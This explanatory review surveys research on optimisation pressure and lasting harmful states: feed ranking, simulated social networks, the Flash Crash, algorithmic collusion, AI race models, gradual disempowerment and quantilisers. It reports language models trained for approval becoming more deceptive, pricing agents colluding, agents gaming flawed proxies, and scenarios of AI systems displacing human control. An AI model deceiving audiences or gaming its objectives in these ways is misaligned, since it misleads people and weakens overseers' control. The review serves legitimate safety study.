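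It also helps to explain why the 2020 experiments found no effect. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and the effects could partly cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but added political and untrustworthy content. Moving only the hostile posts avoids this problem and did not significantly reduce engagement, so platforms might be able to reduce the harm without losing much engagement.

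### Social networks that divide by themselves

Some of the problems attributed to ranking may come from how people choose whom to follow. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simulated platform with 500 users. A language model generated each user's behaviour from a political and personal profile based on a real survey respondent. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about news stories, reposted others' posts and followed each other.

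Users divided sharply by party. The average E–I index, which is the share of ties between groups minus the share within groups, was −0.84, so about 92% of ties were within a group. Attention was also concentrated. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and the Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 if everyone has the same number and close to 1 if one user has them all, was 0.83. More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11, which explains about 1% of the variation.

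Half of each user's timeline consisted of posts from accounts the user didn't follow, and heavily reposted ones were more likely to appear. This is a simple engagement ranking, so Larooij and Törnberg aren't quite right to describe these results as arising without recommendation algorithms.

One of the study's tests removed the popularity ranking and showed the newest posts instead. The Gini coefficient for followers fell to 0.51, and the most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. Ranking by popularity therefore caused much of the concentration of followers, because visible posts gained reposts, which made them more visible. The division by party remained, and the link between partisanship and popularity grew somewhat stronger, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more without the ranking.

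Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning improved the E–I index more than any other remedy, to −0.74, but 87% of ties were still within a group, and attention became slightly more concentrated. Showing people more posts from the other party did almost nothing, because they kept engaging with their own side.

The simulation makes it plausible that users can separate by party without a strong optimiser. It can't show how much of the real separation arises this way, because a language model asked to act as a partisan may stick to its party more strictly than a person would. It is also poor evidence on whether the separation lasts, because the simulated users could follow others but not unfollow them, so divisions could form more easily than they could dissolve.

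Simulated users can help answer simpler questions. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, a 2026 paper by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, had 13,835 simulated users react to real posts over 20 steps. Moving verified news up the feed increased engagement with it more than adding news or attaching a celebrity's name did. The researchers could compare the effect of adding news with results from a study of real people, and it had the same direction and a similar size relative to the amount added. This is encouraging for simulating short-term reactions to posts, but the comparison didn't cover how networks form over time.

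### Language models that compete for an audience

In the feed experiments, people wrote the posts and software chose between them. Software can now also write the posts and learn from which ones win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The title comes from an essay about competition in which the competitors sacrifice what they value.

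For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the messages that most of the simulated people preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict their reasons. A separate model then checked new messages for deception and other harmful content. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after text feedback.

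| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

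Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another, it gave a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of the reported 78.

In the paper's best-known figures, the harms are relative increases. A 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, as Qwen's rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gains in engagement, sales and votes are percentage points above a 50% win rate, so 6.3% means the trained model won 56.3% of comparisons with the untrained one.

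The figures for sales and votes combine results from different training runs. Llama's 6.3-point sales gain came from imitating winners, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation came from text feedback, which raised sales by 5.9 points. In elections, Llama gained 4.9 points, but the reported increases in disinformation and populism came from a Qwen run that gained 2.4 points.

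Some of the increases are also too small to be sure of. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is a change from about 23 bad pitches in 1,024 to about 27, and repeated checks of the untrained model varied by more than that. Qwen's rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Deception and success didn't always rise together. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive, but its sales hardly improved. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of by life story, populism and misrepresentation still rose, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%.

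Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the rate for the simulated audience. This supports only part of the result, because the test measured how persuasive the sales pitches were and didn't cover elections or social media. The training also rewarded only the first impression, because the simulated customers never received the product, while real customers can return it or leave a bad review if a claim turns out to be false.

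The study is good evidence that training for approval can increase deception as a side effect, at least in some settings. It doesn't show a market becoming persistently dishonest, because the models were trained only once and never had to regain the trust of an audience they had misled.

### An extreme that lasted minutes

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, analyses trading records for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A large automated selling program that ran very quickly triggered the collapse.

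According to a report US regulators published later that year, a large investor wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, and set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price. Volume was a proxy for how many contracts the market could absorb, which is reasonable in calm conditions because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

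The proxy failed because the first buyers included high-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long. They soon sold the contracts on, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would aim to sell 9,000. If traders then passed the same contracts around twice as often, it would aim to sell 18,000, even if no new buyers wanted to keep them.

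The E-mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't change their pattern of trading as prices fell. The traders didn't need to panic to cause the fall, because their programs' usual behaviour was unstable in combination.

The exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to rise, even though the selling program was still running during the first few minutes of the recovery. Shares were priced so far below their worth that buyers could expect a quick profit, which attracted enough of them to outweigh the selling.

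The crash is therefore a clear case of automated trading producing an extreme outcome, but a poor example of *strong* optimisation. A more capable program would have slowed its selling as the price fell, to get more money for its owner. The low prices didn't last, but some investors lost money by selling at the bottom, and exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

### High prices that sellers have no reason to leave

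Restoring forces are weaker when leaving a harmful state costs money. In *tacit collusion*, competing sellers keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut.

Suppose two shops each earn 10 a day if both charge a high price and 4 a day if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns 15 that day and the other earns nothing. But if the other shop cuts its price too the next day and both then return to the high price, the first shop has earned 15 + 4 = 19 over the two days instead of 20. Software makes the cut even less attractive by responding sooner. If the other shop matches the price within an hour, the first gains only about 0.2 and then loses 6 for each day that prices stay low.

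In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had instructed them to collude and they could not communicate. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

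This fits the definition of an attractor state better than anything in the feed experiments, because the researchers disturbed the system and watched it return. The harm to customers would last as long as the algorithms kept competing in the same conditions. This failure differs from Goodhart's law, though, because the sellers want profit and the algorithms deliver it at other people's expense.

Financial markets may be vulnerable too. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated traders that had private information about an asset and learned by trial and error how aggressively to trade on it. The traders earned more than they would have under competition, again without agreeing or communicating, and prices reflected their information less well.

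Their collusion had two causes. In some conditions, the traders learned to hold back because aggressive trading would provoke the others, as in the example of the shops. In other conditions, they learned badly. When an aggressive strategy lost money a few times by chance, a trader would stop trying it and never discover that it was profitable. When all the traders had this bias, they all traded too cautiously and shared the extra profit. Better learning should weaken this second kind of collusion, whereas the first depends on traders learning how their rivals respond.

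These results come from simplified markets, where the same few algorithms compete, often over hundreds of thousands of rounds. Real sellers face new competitors, changing costs and customers who go elsewhere, any of which could bring prices down. The damage is also limited because algorithms that pursue profit should not raise prices above what a monopolist would charge. Above that price, sellers lose more from departing customers than they gain from those who stay.

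## Whether competition leads societies into harmful states that last

The pricing algorithms did well at their customers' expense, but competition can also leave the competitors worse off. Suppose some firms in an industry pay for safety measures that customers can't see, while others spend the money on growth. The careless firms gain market share every year, and the careful ones must copy them or shrink. This can happen even if every owner would prefer a safe industry.

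The idea that competition can lead societies into lasting harmful states is central to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which applies it to cases ranging from arms races to factory wages. Once one competitor gains an advantage by giving up something people value, the others must give it up too or be outcompeted. After they have all done so, no one has an advantage and what people valued has been lost.

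How quickly careless firms displace careful ones depends on how much faster they grow. If careless firms start with 1% of the market and grow 2 percentage points a year faster than careful ones, they take about 230 years to reach half the market. With an advantage of 10 points, they take about 46 years. A small advantage leaves a lot of time for customers or regulators to respond.

Alexander lists four things that have slowed such races: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and voters, and coordination. New technology can weaken some of these. For example, a factory owner has to let workers rest and pay them enough to stay, but doesn't have to do either for robots.

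Competition doesn't always require a sacrifice. A better machine can make a factory both safer and more profitable. *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier* describes a frontier where such gains run out, and a society can gain competitiveness or more of what people value only by giving up some of the other. This resembles the fence in Karwowski and colleagues' account of AI training. But a commenter points out that a society at this frontier could move along it in either direction, so the selection argument also needs evidence that the pressure to compete is stronger than the pressure to protect what people value.

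A race like this can last because no firm gains by being the only one to leave. But if a law makes every firm pay for the safety measures, paying for them puts no firm at a disadvantage to the others. Whether the harmful state lasts depends on whether people can agree on such a law and enforce it.

### A race between AI developers

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

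A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and that win is now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

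s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%.

Each team has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If all the teams took full precautions, their chances of winning would be the same, but each team's expected payoff would be 0.2. The race therefore leaves every team worse off, yet any team that took full precautions alone would do even worse.

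If each team knows only its own capability, the less capable teams take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could draw level by cutting its safety to 0.3, which would make a win worth 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.6 × 0.5, so the second team has no reason to cut its safety.

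The risk of disaster when μ = 2 is:

| Teams | Enmity | Capabilities unknown | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity (e) and a greater importance of skill (μ) reduce the risk in every version of the model. More teams and more information usually increase it. However, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower it, because the winner is then more likely to be a capable team that took few risks. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Making capabilities public can also be safer than keeping them private when μ and e are both low. For two teams with μ = 0.5 and e = 0.25, the risk is 42% with public information and 73% with private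 information.

The reply *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander's pessimism depends on people being completely selfish, and suggests that niceness would win even if people were 95% selfish. In the race model, a team that values a rival's success at 5% of its own has an enmity of 0.95. With five teams and unknown capabilities, this reduces the risk only from 60% to 58%. A little goodwill could have a larger effect where people can punish those who break a rule. If a few are willing to enforce the rule at some loss to themselves, everyone else may no longer gain by cheating.

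The race model describes precisely how competitors can reach a result that none of them wants. But the percentages depend on μ and e, and Armstrong and colleagues don't try to estimate either for real developers. They also assume that cutting precautions leads to disaster with a definite probability, so the model can't be evidence that the danger exists. Because the race ends when one team wins, the model doesn't cover what happens after a disaster or whether people could recover.

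### How people could lose influence gradually

Competition could also do lasting harm without a single disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies through many small decisions to replace human work and judgement with AI. They don't assume a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a plan by AI systems to seize power.

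The argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. People influence institutions deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think we tend to underestimate this second kind of influence because we have never seen a society without it.

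In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century. Firms pay workers, who spend their wages on what they want, so firms have a reason to produce it. If AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for most human work, less of the money goes to workers. Households then have less influence over what the economy produces, unless governments redistribute money on an unprecedented scale.

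The selection argument also applies when competitors give up human involvement. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose to one that lets faster AI systems decide. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves employers more dependent on AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people might be richer than they are today but have little influence over how the economy develops. In *absolute* disempowerment, they might struggle to afford food or energy because AI systems use the same land and resources more profitably. Only the second is clearly catastrophic for material welfare, but Kulveit and colleagues also consider the first an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct its own future.

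Governments could follow a similar course. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect, and automated police and soldiers would make the government less dependent on human supporters.

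In culture, the argument is that an idea that ruined the people who held it has usually disappeared along with them, which limited the damage, but AI systems could keep spreading such an idea without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the mild early example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, news outlets wrote about it, and this material became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The character spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

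The three systems can also weaken one another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, and favourable laws and public opinion then help it replace more workers. Attempts to help can also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, it solves the immediate problem of lost wages, but citizens then depend on the government more than it depends on them.

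### Which restoring forces would have to fail

The argument for persistence depends on several restoring forces failing at about the same time:

| Restoring force | How it works today | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Workers can strike or avoid harmful industries | Employers can use AI instead |
| Spending | Firms make what households will buy | Households have a smaller share of income |
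| Taxation | Governments need productive citizens | AI profits pay for government |
| Refusal of orders | Soldiers, police and officials can disobey | Automated systems replace them |
| Revolt | Rulers fear protest and unrest | AI surveillance helps rulers stop it early |
| Cultural selection | Harmful ideas die out with their followers | AI systems keep spreading them |
| Checks between institutions | Governments regulate markets, and public opinion constrains governments | Power in one system buys influence in the others |

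Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have recovered from terrible governments and ideologies, but argue that those systems still needed people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI did all the work, a government could fail its population completely and still function. This is the best part of the argument for persistence, because it gives a specific reason why past recoveries may be a poor guide to the future.

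However, almost all of this is a description rather than a model. Kulveit and colleagues explain why each link might exist but don't measure its strength, which determines whether the losses level off. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence on some scale, and each point lost in the economy causes a loss of half a point in politics, and vice versa. They then lose 5 points in politics, another 2.5 in the economy, and so on. Their total economic loss levels off at about 13 points, so the two systems reinforce each other without a collapse. If each point lost instead causes a loss of 1.1 points in the other system, every round of losses is larger than the last, and the decline continues until something else stops it.

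The comparison with rentier states is also suggestive rather than decisive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's source of income doesn't determine how it treats its citizens. But Norway also taxes its citizens and needs their work, so it doesn't show how a government would treat citizens whose taxes and work it didn't need.

### Breakdown or central control

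In the two-part video series *In Search of the Third Attractor*, Schmachtenberger describes two ways societies could fail as technology becomes more powerful. One is a chaotic breakdown, in which one catastrophe may lead to others. The other is oppressive central control, which governments might impose to prevent such a breakdown. The "third attractor" would be a future that avoids both.

Each remedy can increase the other danger. If cheap biotechnology allowed small groups to make a deadly pathogen, for example, a government could monitor every laboratory and equipment purchase, but this would also help it find and suppress its opponents. Citizens could protect themselves from such a government by spreading power and technical knowledge more widely, but then more groups would be able to make the pathogen.

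This is a useful description of a dilemma, but Schmachtenberger uses "attractor" loosely, to mean a likely outcome. The account has no equations from which we could work out whether a disturbed society would return to either outcome, how large each outcome's basin is, or whether a stable middle state exists. In the toy equation introduced at the start, the middle attracts the system whenever the restoring force is stronger than the outward pressure, so two dangerous extremes don't rule out a safe state between them.

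A breakdown that left people alive and able to rebuild might be temporary, whereas central control could last longer because rulers would work to preserve it. But rulers have so far needed generals, officials and police, any of whom could turn against them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could reduce this dependence, so it is easier to see how central control could persist with advanced AI than without it.

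### Resistance and slow institutions

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that a smooth decline is unlikely because people would notice it and respond. Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that worsens the problem but omitting feedback that would slow it down.

One such response is organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier workers. People also tend to resist when they feel their freedom is threatened, although some may become attached to AI companions and defend them.

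Expectations about a technology can change events before it arrives. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause the failure. Fear of a powerful AI could similarly lead to laws or protests that prevent anyone from building it. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a large, sudden shift in society caused by the expectation of a technological one.

Countries are also likely to take different paths. The European Union has stronger traditions of job protection and market regulation than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies and public debate. Disempowerment in one would not automatically spread to the others, and people elsewhere could see what had gone wrong. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic rivalry to push countries towards the same technology.

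Jedlička's criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss regulation, redistribution and revolt but argue that these would fail. The historical examples are also mixed evidence, since machine-breaking had little lasting effect and didn't stop the mechanisation of the textile industry.

The critique is therefore stronger against a smooth decline than against a lasting one. Jedlička accepts that a government could suppress a revolt and strengthen the existing order for decades, or permanently. Events could also follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. Some of the mechanisms in the critique can also make harm last. For example, early technical standards can become very expensive to reverse once everyone has built around them, as happened with the width of railway tracks. This process could preserve a bad choice as well as a good one.

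In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider the technology transformative. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

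If they are right, restoring forces would have more time to work, and institutions could adapt before AI replaced most human judgement. But a slow process can still cause harm, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual progress in AI would be enough to do so. Slower change helps only if people use the extra time to respond. Kapoor and colleagues call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

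### How long a difference can last

Even if a society entered a harmful state, later events could end that state. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney examines this problem for people trying to improve the far future. Suppose they want the world to be in a good state S rather than not-S. Their success makes a lasting difference only if S would persist and not-S would also have persisted without their work. If the world would soon have reached S anyway, their work makes a difference for only a short time.

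Tarsney calls the events that wipe out such differences *exogenous nullifying events*. A negative one puts the world into not-S, and a positive one puts it into S, whatever state it was in before. In Tarsney's main example, S means that an intelligent civilisation exists in the part of the universe we could reach. A self-destructive war would be a negative event, and the evolution of a new intelligent species after our extinction would be a positive one.

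If such events happen at a constant average rate r, the chance that none has happened by time t is

e^(−rt)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the enmity in the race model. At a rate of one event per thousand years, a difference has a 90% chance of surviving for a century, a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years, and a chance of about one in 22,000 of surviving for ten thousand. Tarsney applies the formula to the period that begins a thousand years from now, but the arithmetic is the same for any period.

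In gradual disempowerment, a positive event might be a successful revolution or a technical failure that made institutions depend on people again. The formula is a reason to doubt claims that disempowerment would be permanent, because if such events occur at a constant rate, however low, the chance that the state lasts forever is zero.

But a difference can also fade because the better outcome didn't last, so fading doesn't mean that things will turn out well. Suppose events that restore human control happen once per thousand years on average, and events that remove it happen three times. The combined rate, r, is then four events per thousand years, so whether people have control today makes little difference after a few centuries. But the world would spend three-quarters of its time without human control.

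Tarsney assumes that the rate is constant, partly for simplicity and partly to test the case for prioritising the far future under unfavourable conditions. Some people expect the risk of catastrophe to fall once humanity gets through the present period. Tarsney replies that this is speculative, since the risks that worry us most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago.

A harmful state could also become harder to overturn over time, for instance if its rulers got better at detecting opposition. Suppose the chance of it being overturned starts at about 1% a year and halves every century. The state then has about a 24% chance of lasting forever. Whether disempowerment would be permanent therefore depends on how the yearly chance of recovery changes while it lasts, and we can't learn that from the formula or the historical record.

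### How a simulation divides starting points into basins

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) uses equations to model how human well-being, AI development, governance and conflict change in a society. In these equations, people and AI benefit from each other, governance limits conflict, and conflict grows when the relationship becomes one-sided. Chakraborty ran the equations from many starting points and recorded where each run ended, to find out which starting points lead to which outcomes.

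Chakraborty varied the starting levels of AI development and governance on a grid of 35 by 35, which gives 1,225 starting points:

| Final state | Share of starting points | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 52.5% | 643 |
| AI domination | 40.5% | 496 |
| Low-benefit lock-in | 7.0% | 86 |

The starting level of AI development mattered most. Low and moderate levels mostly led to coexistence, whatever the starting level of governance, and higher levels mostly led to domination. A narrow range of levels in between led to lock-in, where people and AI remained in a stable relationship that benefited them little.

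In separate runs, removing governance lowered an index of coexistence from 0.99 to 0.32 and produced AI domination. Too much governance prevented domination but held back AI development so much that the index was only 0.35. Chakraborty also disturbed the system after it had settled. Without governance, it quickly returned to its bad state, which is how an attractor behaves. Fast recovery is therefore desirable only if the system returns to a good state.

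These shares depend on the equations Chakraborty chose and on giving every starting point on the grid equal weight, so they aren't forecasts. A figure of 40.5% doesn't mean that AI has a 40.5% chance of dominating people. The toy equation shows how much the choice of grid matters. When its two extremes are attractors, the boundary between their basins is at 0, so a grid evenly spaced from −1 to 1 puts half of the starting points in each basin. With the same equation, a grid evenly spaced from −1 to 3 puts about three-quarters of them in the basin of the positive extreme.

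The results depend on the equations as much as on the grid. In Chakraborty's tests, raising the benefit people get from AI from a very low level caused a sharp change from likely domination to coexistence. Chakraborty also proves that the general version of the model reaches the same final state from every starting point if a certain stability condition holds. The simulation has three kinds of outcome, so that guarantee can't apply to it.

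A forecast would require measurements of where societies are now and how strongly each quantity affects the others. Chakraborty doesn't attempt this, and describes the simulations as tests of a simplified model rather than measurements of real societies.

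## Ways to limit optimisation or change what it rewards

People can also act before a system reaches a harmful state, by reducing the pressure on it, changing the target it optimises, or strengthening the forces that would bring it back. An agreed limit on how capable AI systems may become would reduce the pressure. A law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause changes the target, because harm then lowers profit. A stock exchange that pauses trading during a crash is trying to strengthen a restoring force.

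Governments and exchanges have used lawsuits, audits and trading halts for decades, so researchers can study the results. AI developers routinely use KL penalties and early stopping to limit optimisation during training, but researchers have tested stricter limits only on a small scale. An industry-wide limit on AI capabilities is still a proposal.

### Choosing from the best of ordinary behaviour

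Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed a *quantiliser*, a system that ranks possible actions by their proxy scores, as a maximiser does, but picks at random from the top fraction q. The actions come from a *base distribution* of ordinary behaviour, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes a quantiliser as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

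A quantiliser with q = 0.01 takes any given action at most 100 times as often as the base distribution does. If ordinary behaviour has an expected harm of 0.0001 that the proxy leaves out, the quantiliser's expected harm of this kind is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. It reaches that limit only if all the harm comes from actions with proxy scores in the top 1%. A maximiser has no such limit, because the highest-scoring action may be disastrous.

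This is stricter than a KL penalty. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed reward, a model could make a rare jackpot ten million times more likely with almost no KL divergence. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could make it at most 100 times more likely.

A smaller q brings a higher proxy score but a weaker guarantee. Suppose the proxy scores of ordinary actions follow a standard bell curve, hidden costs are on the same scale, and a single action can be arbitrarily bad:

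| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.01 | 2.66 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 0.1 | 3.27 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 1 | 2.96 |
| 0.00001 | 4.48 | 10 | −5.52 |

The guarantee is highest, at about 3.36, when q is around 0.0004. But if the ordinary cost is 0.01, a hundred times the designer's estimate, the same q guarantees only −21. The designer therefore needs a good estimate of the costs that were too hard to include in the proxy.

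The guarantee also requires that the proxy never greatly underrates an action. Suppose ordinary behaviour causes hidden harms that average 10 and hidden benefits that also average 10, so it looks harmless overall. A quantiliser could select the actions with the harms and miss those with the benefits. *When to use quantilization* shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee. It also shows that if hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits aren't, either imitation or straightforward maximising gives a better guarantee than any quantiliser in between.

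*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. A one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. A car was supposed to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In a pinball game, an agent could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximised the proxy gamed it in all three tasks and did worse than quantilisers that learned from the best human recordings.

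However, a quantiliser clearly beat a program that imitated all the recordings only in the hopping task. In the other two, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the experiment doesn't confirm the theory. Carey also had just 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1% was about four games, too few to learn much from.

### Where quantilisers fall short

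A quantiliser is only as safe as its base distribution. If it learns from people who often take unsafe shortcuts, it will often take them too. MIRI accepts that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution and that ordinary quantilisers do badly when they make repeated decisions.

Suppose the cost in the example is a disaster, so that each decision has up to a 1% chance of causing one. Over 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster could reach 63%, compared with 1% for ordinary behaviour. Harm that takes several steps is a bigger problem. If a dangerous plan needs three actions and the quantiliser makes each 100 times more likely, the whole plan becomes a million times more likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent, and a plan like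 this might violate that assumption.

Another worry is that a system which needs only a good enough result might build a maximiser to get it. MIRI replies that a quantiliser would rarely do this if handing the work to a maximiser is very unusual in the base distribution.

Similar methods exist for language models that choose among many draft answers. The method in *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) randomises the choice instead of always keeping the highest-scoring answer. If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the amount of randomness is set to 2, the average error of the chosen answer levels off at 0.5 as the model writes more answers. Always keeping the highest-scoring of a million answers would give an average error of 4.9 if the answers differed only in their errors.

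Such limits also reduce the benefits of optimisation. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that a system can stay close to ordinary behaviour by not optimising. In its bound on lost usefulness, a tighter limit reduces the part of the loss caused by errors in the reward but increases another part, so a limit can be too tight as well as too loose. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proves that limiting the distance from the starting system also limits how much the proxy can overrate the result. But this is useful only if somebody knows how wrong the proxy can be at that distance, which takes separate experiments to find out.

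Distance also differs from danger, as *MONA* (2025) says of KL penalties. A robot that hums while it works is unusual but harmless, and a prescription with one wrong digit can be dangerous even though it looks almost like a correct one.

Even a quantiliser that worked perfectly could lose to a competitor that optimises harder. In the table, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 gets an average proxy score of 2.67, while a rival that takes the best of a million ordinary actions gets about 4.9. If customers judge by the proxy, they will choose the rival. A company that limits its own systems therefore has a reason to want the same limit applied to everyone.

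### Limits that AI companies would share

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Under the proposal, a company would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman didn't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

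Their suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies measure it after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had proposed this yardstick eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later methods mainly harness it.

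Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives good evidence for the first objection by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit based on perplexity would not have distinguished between them.

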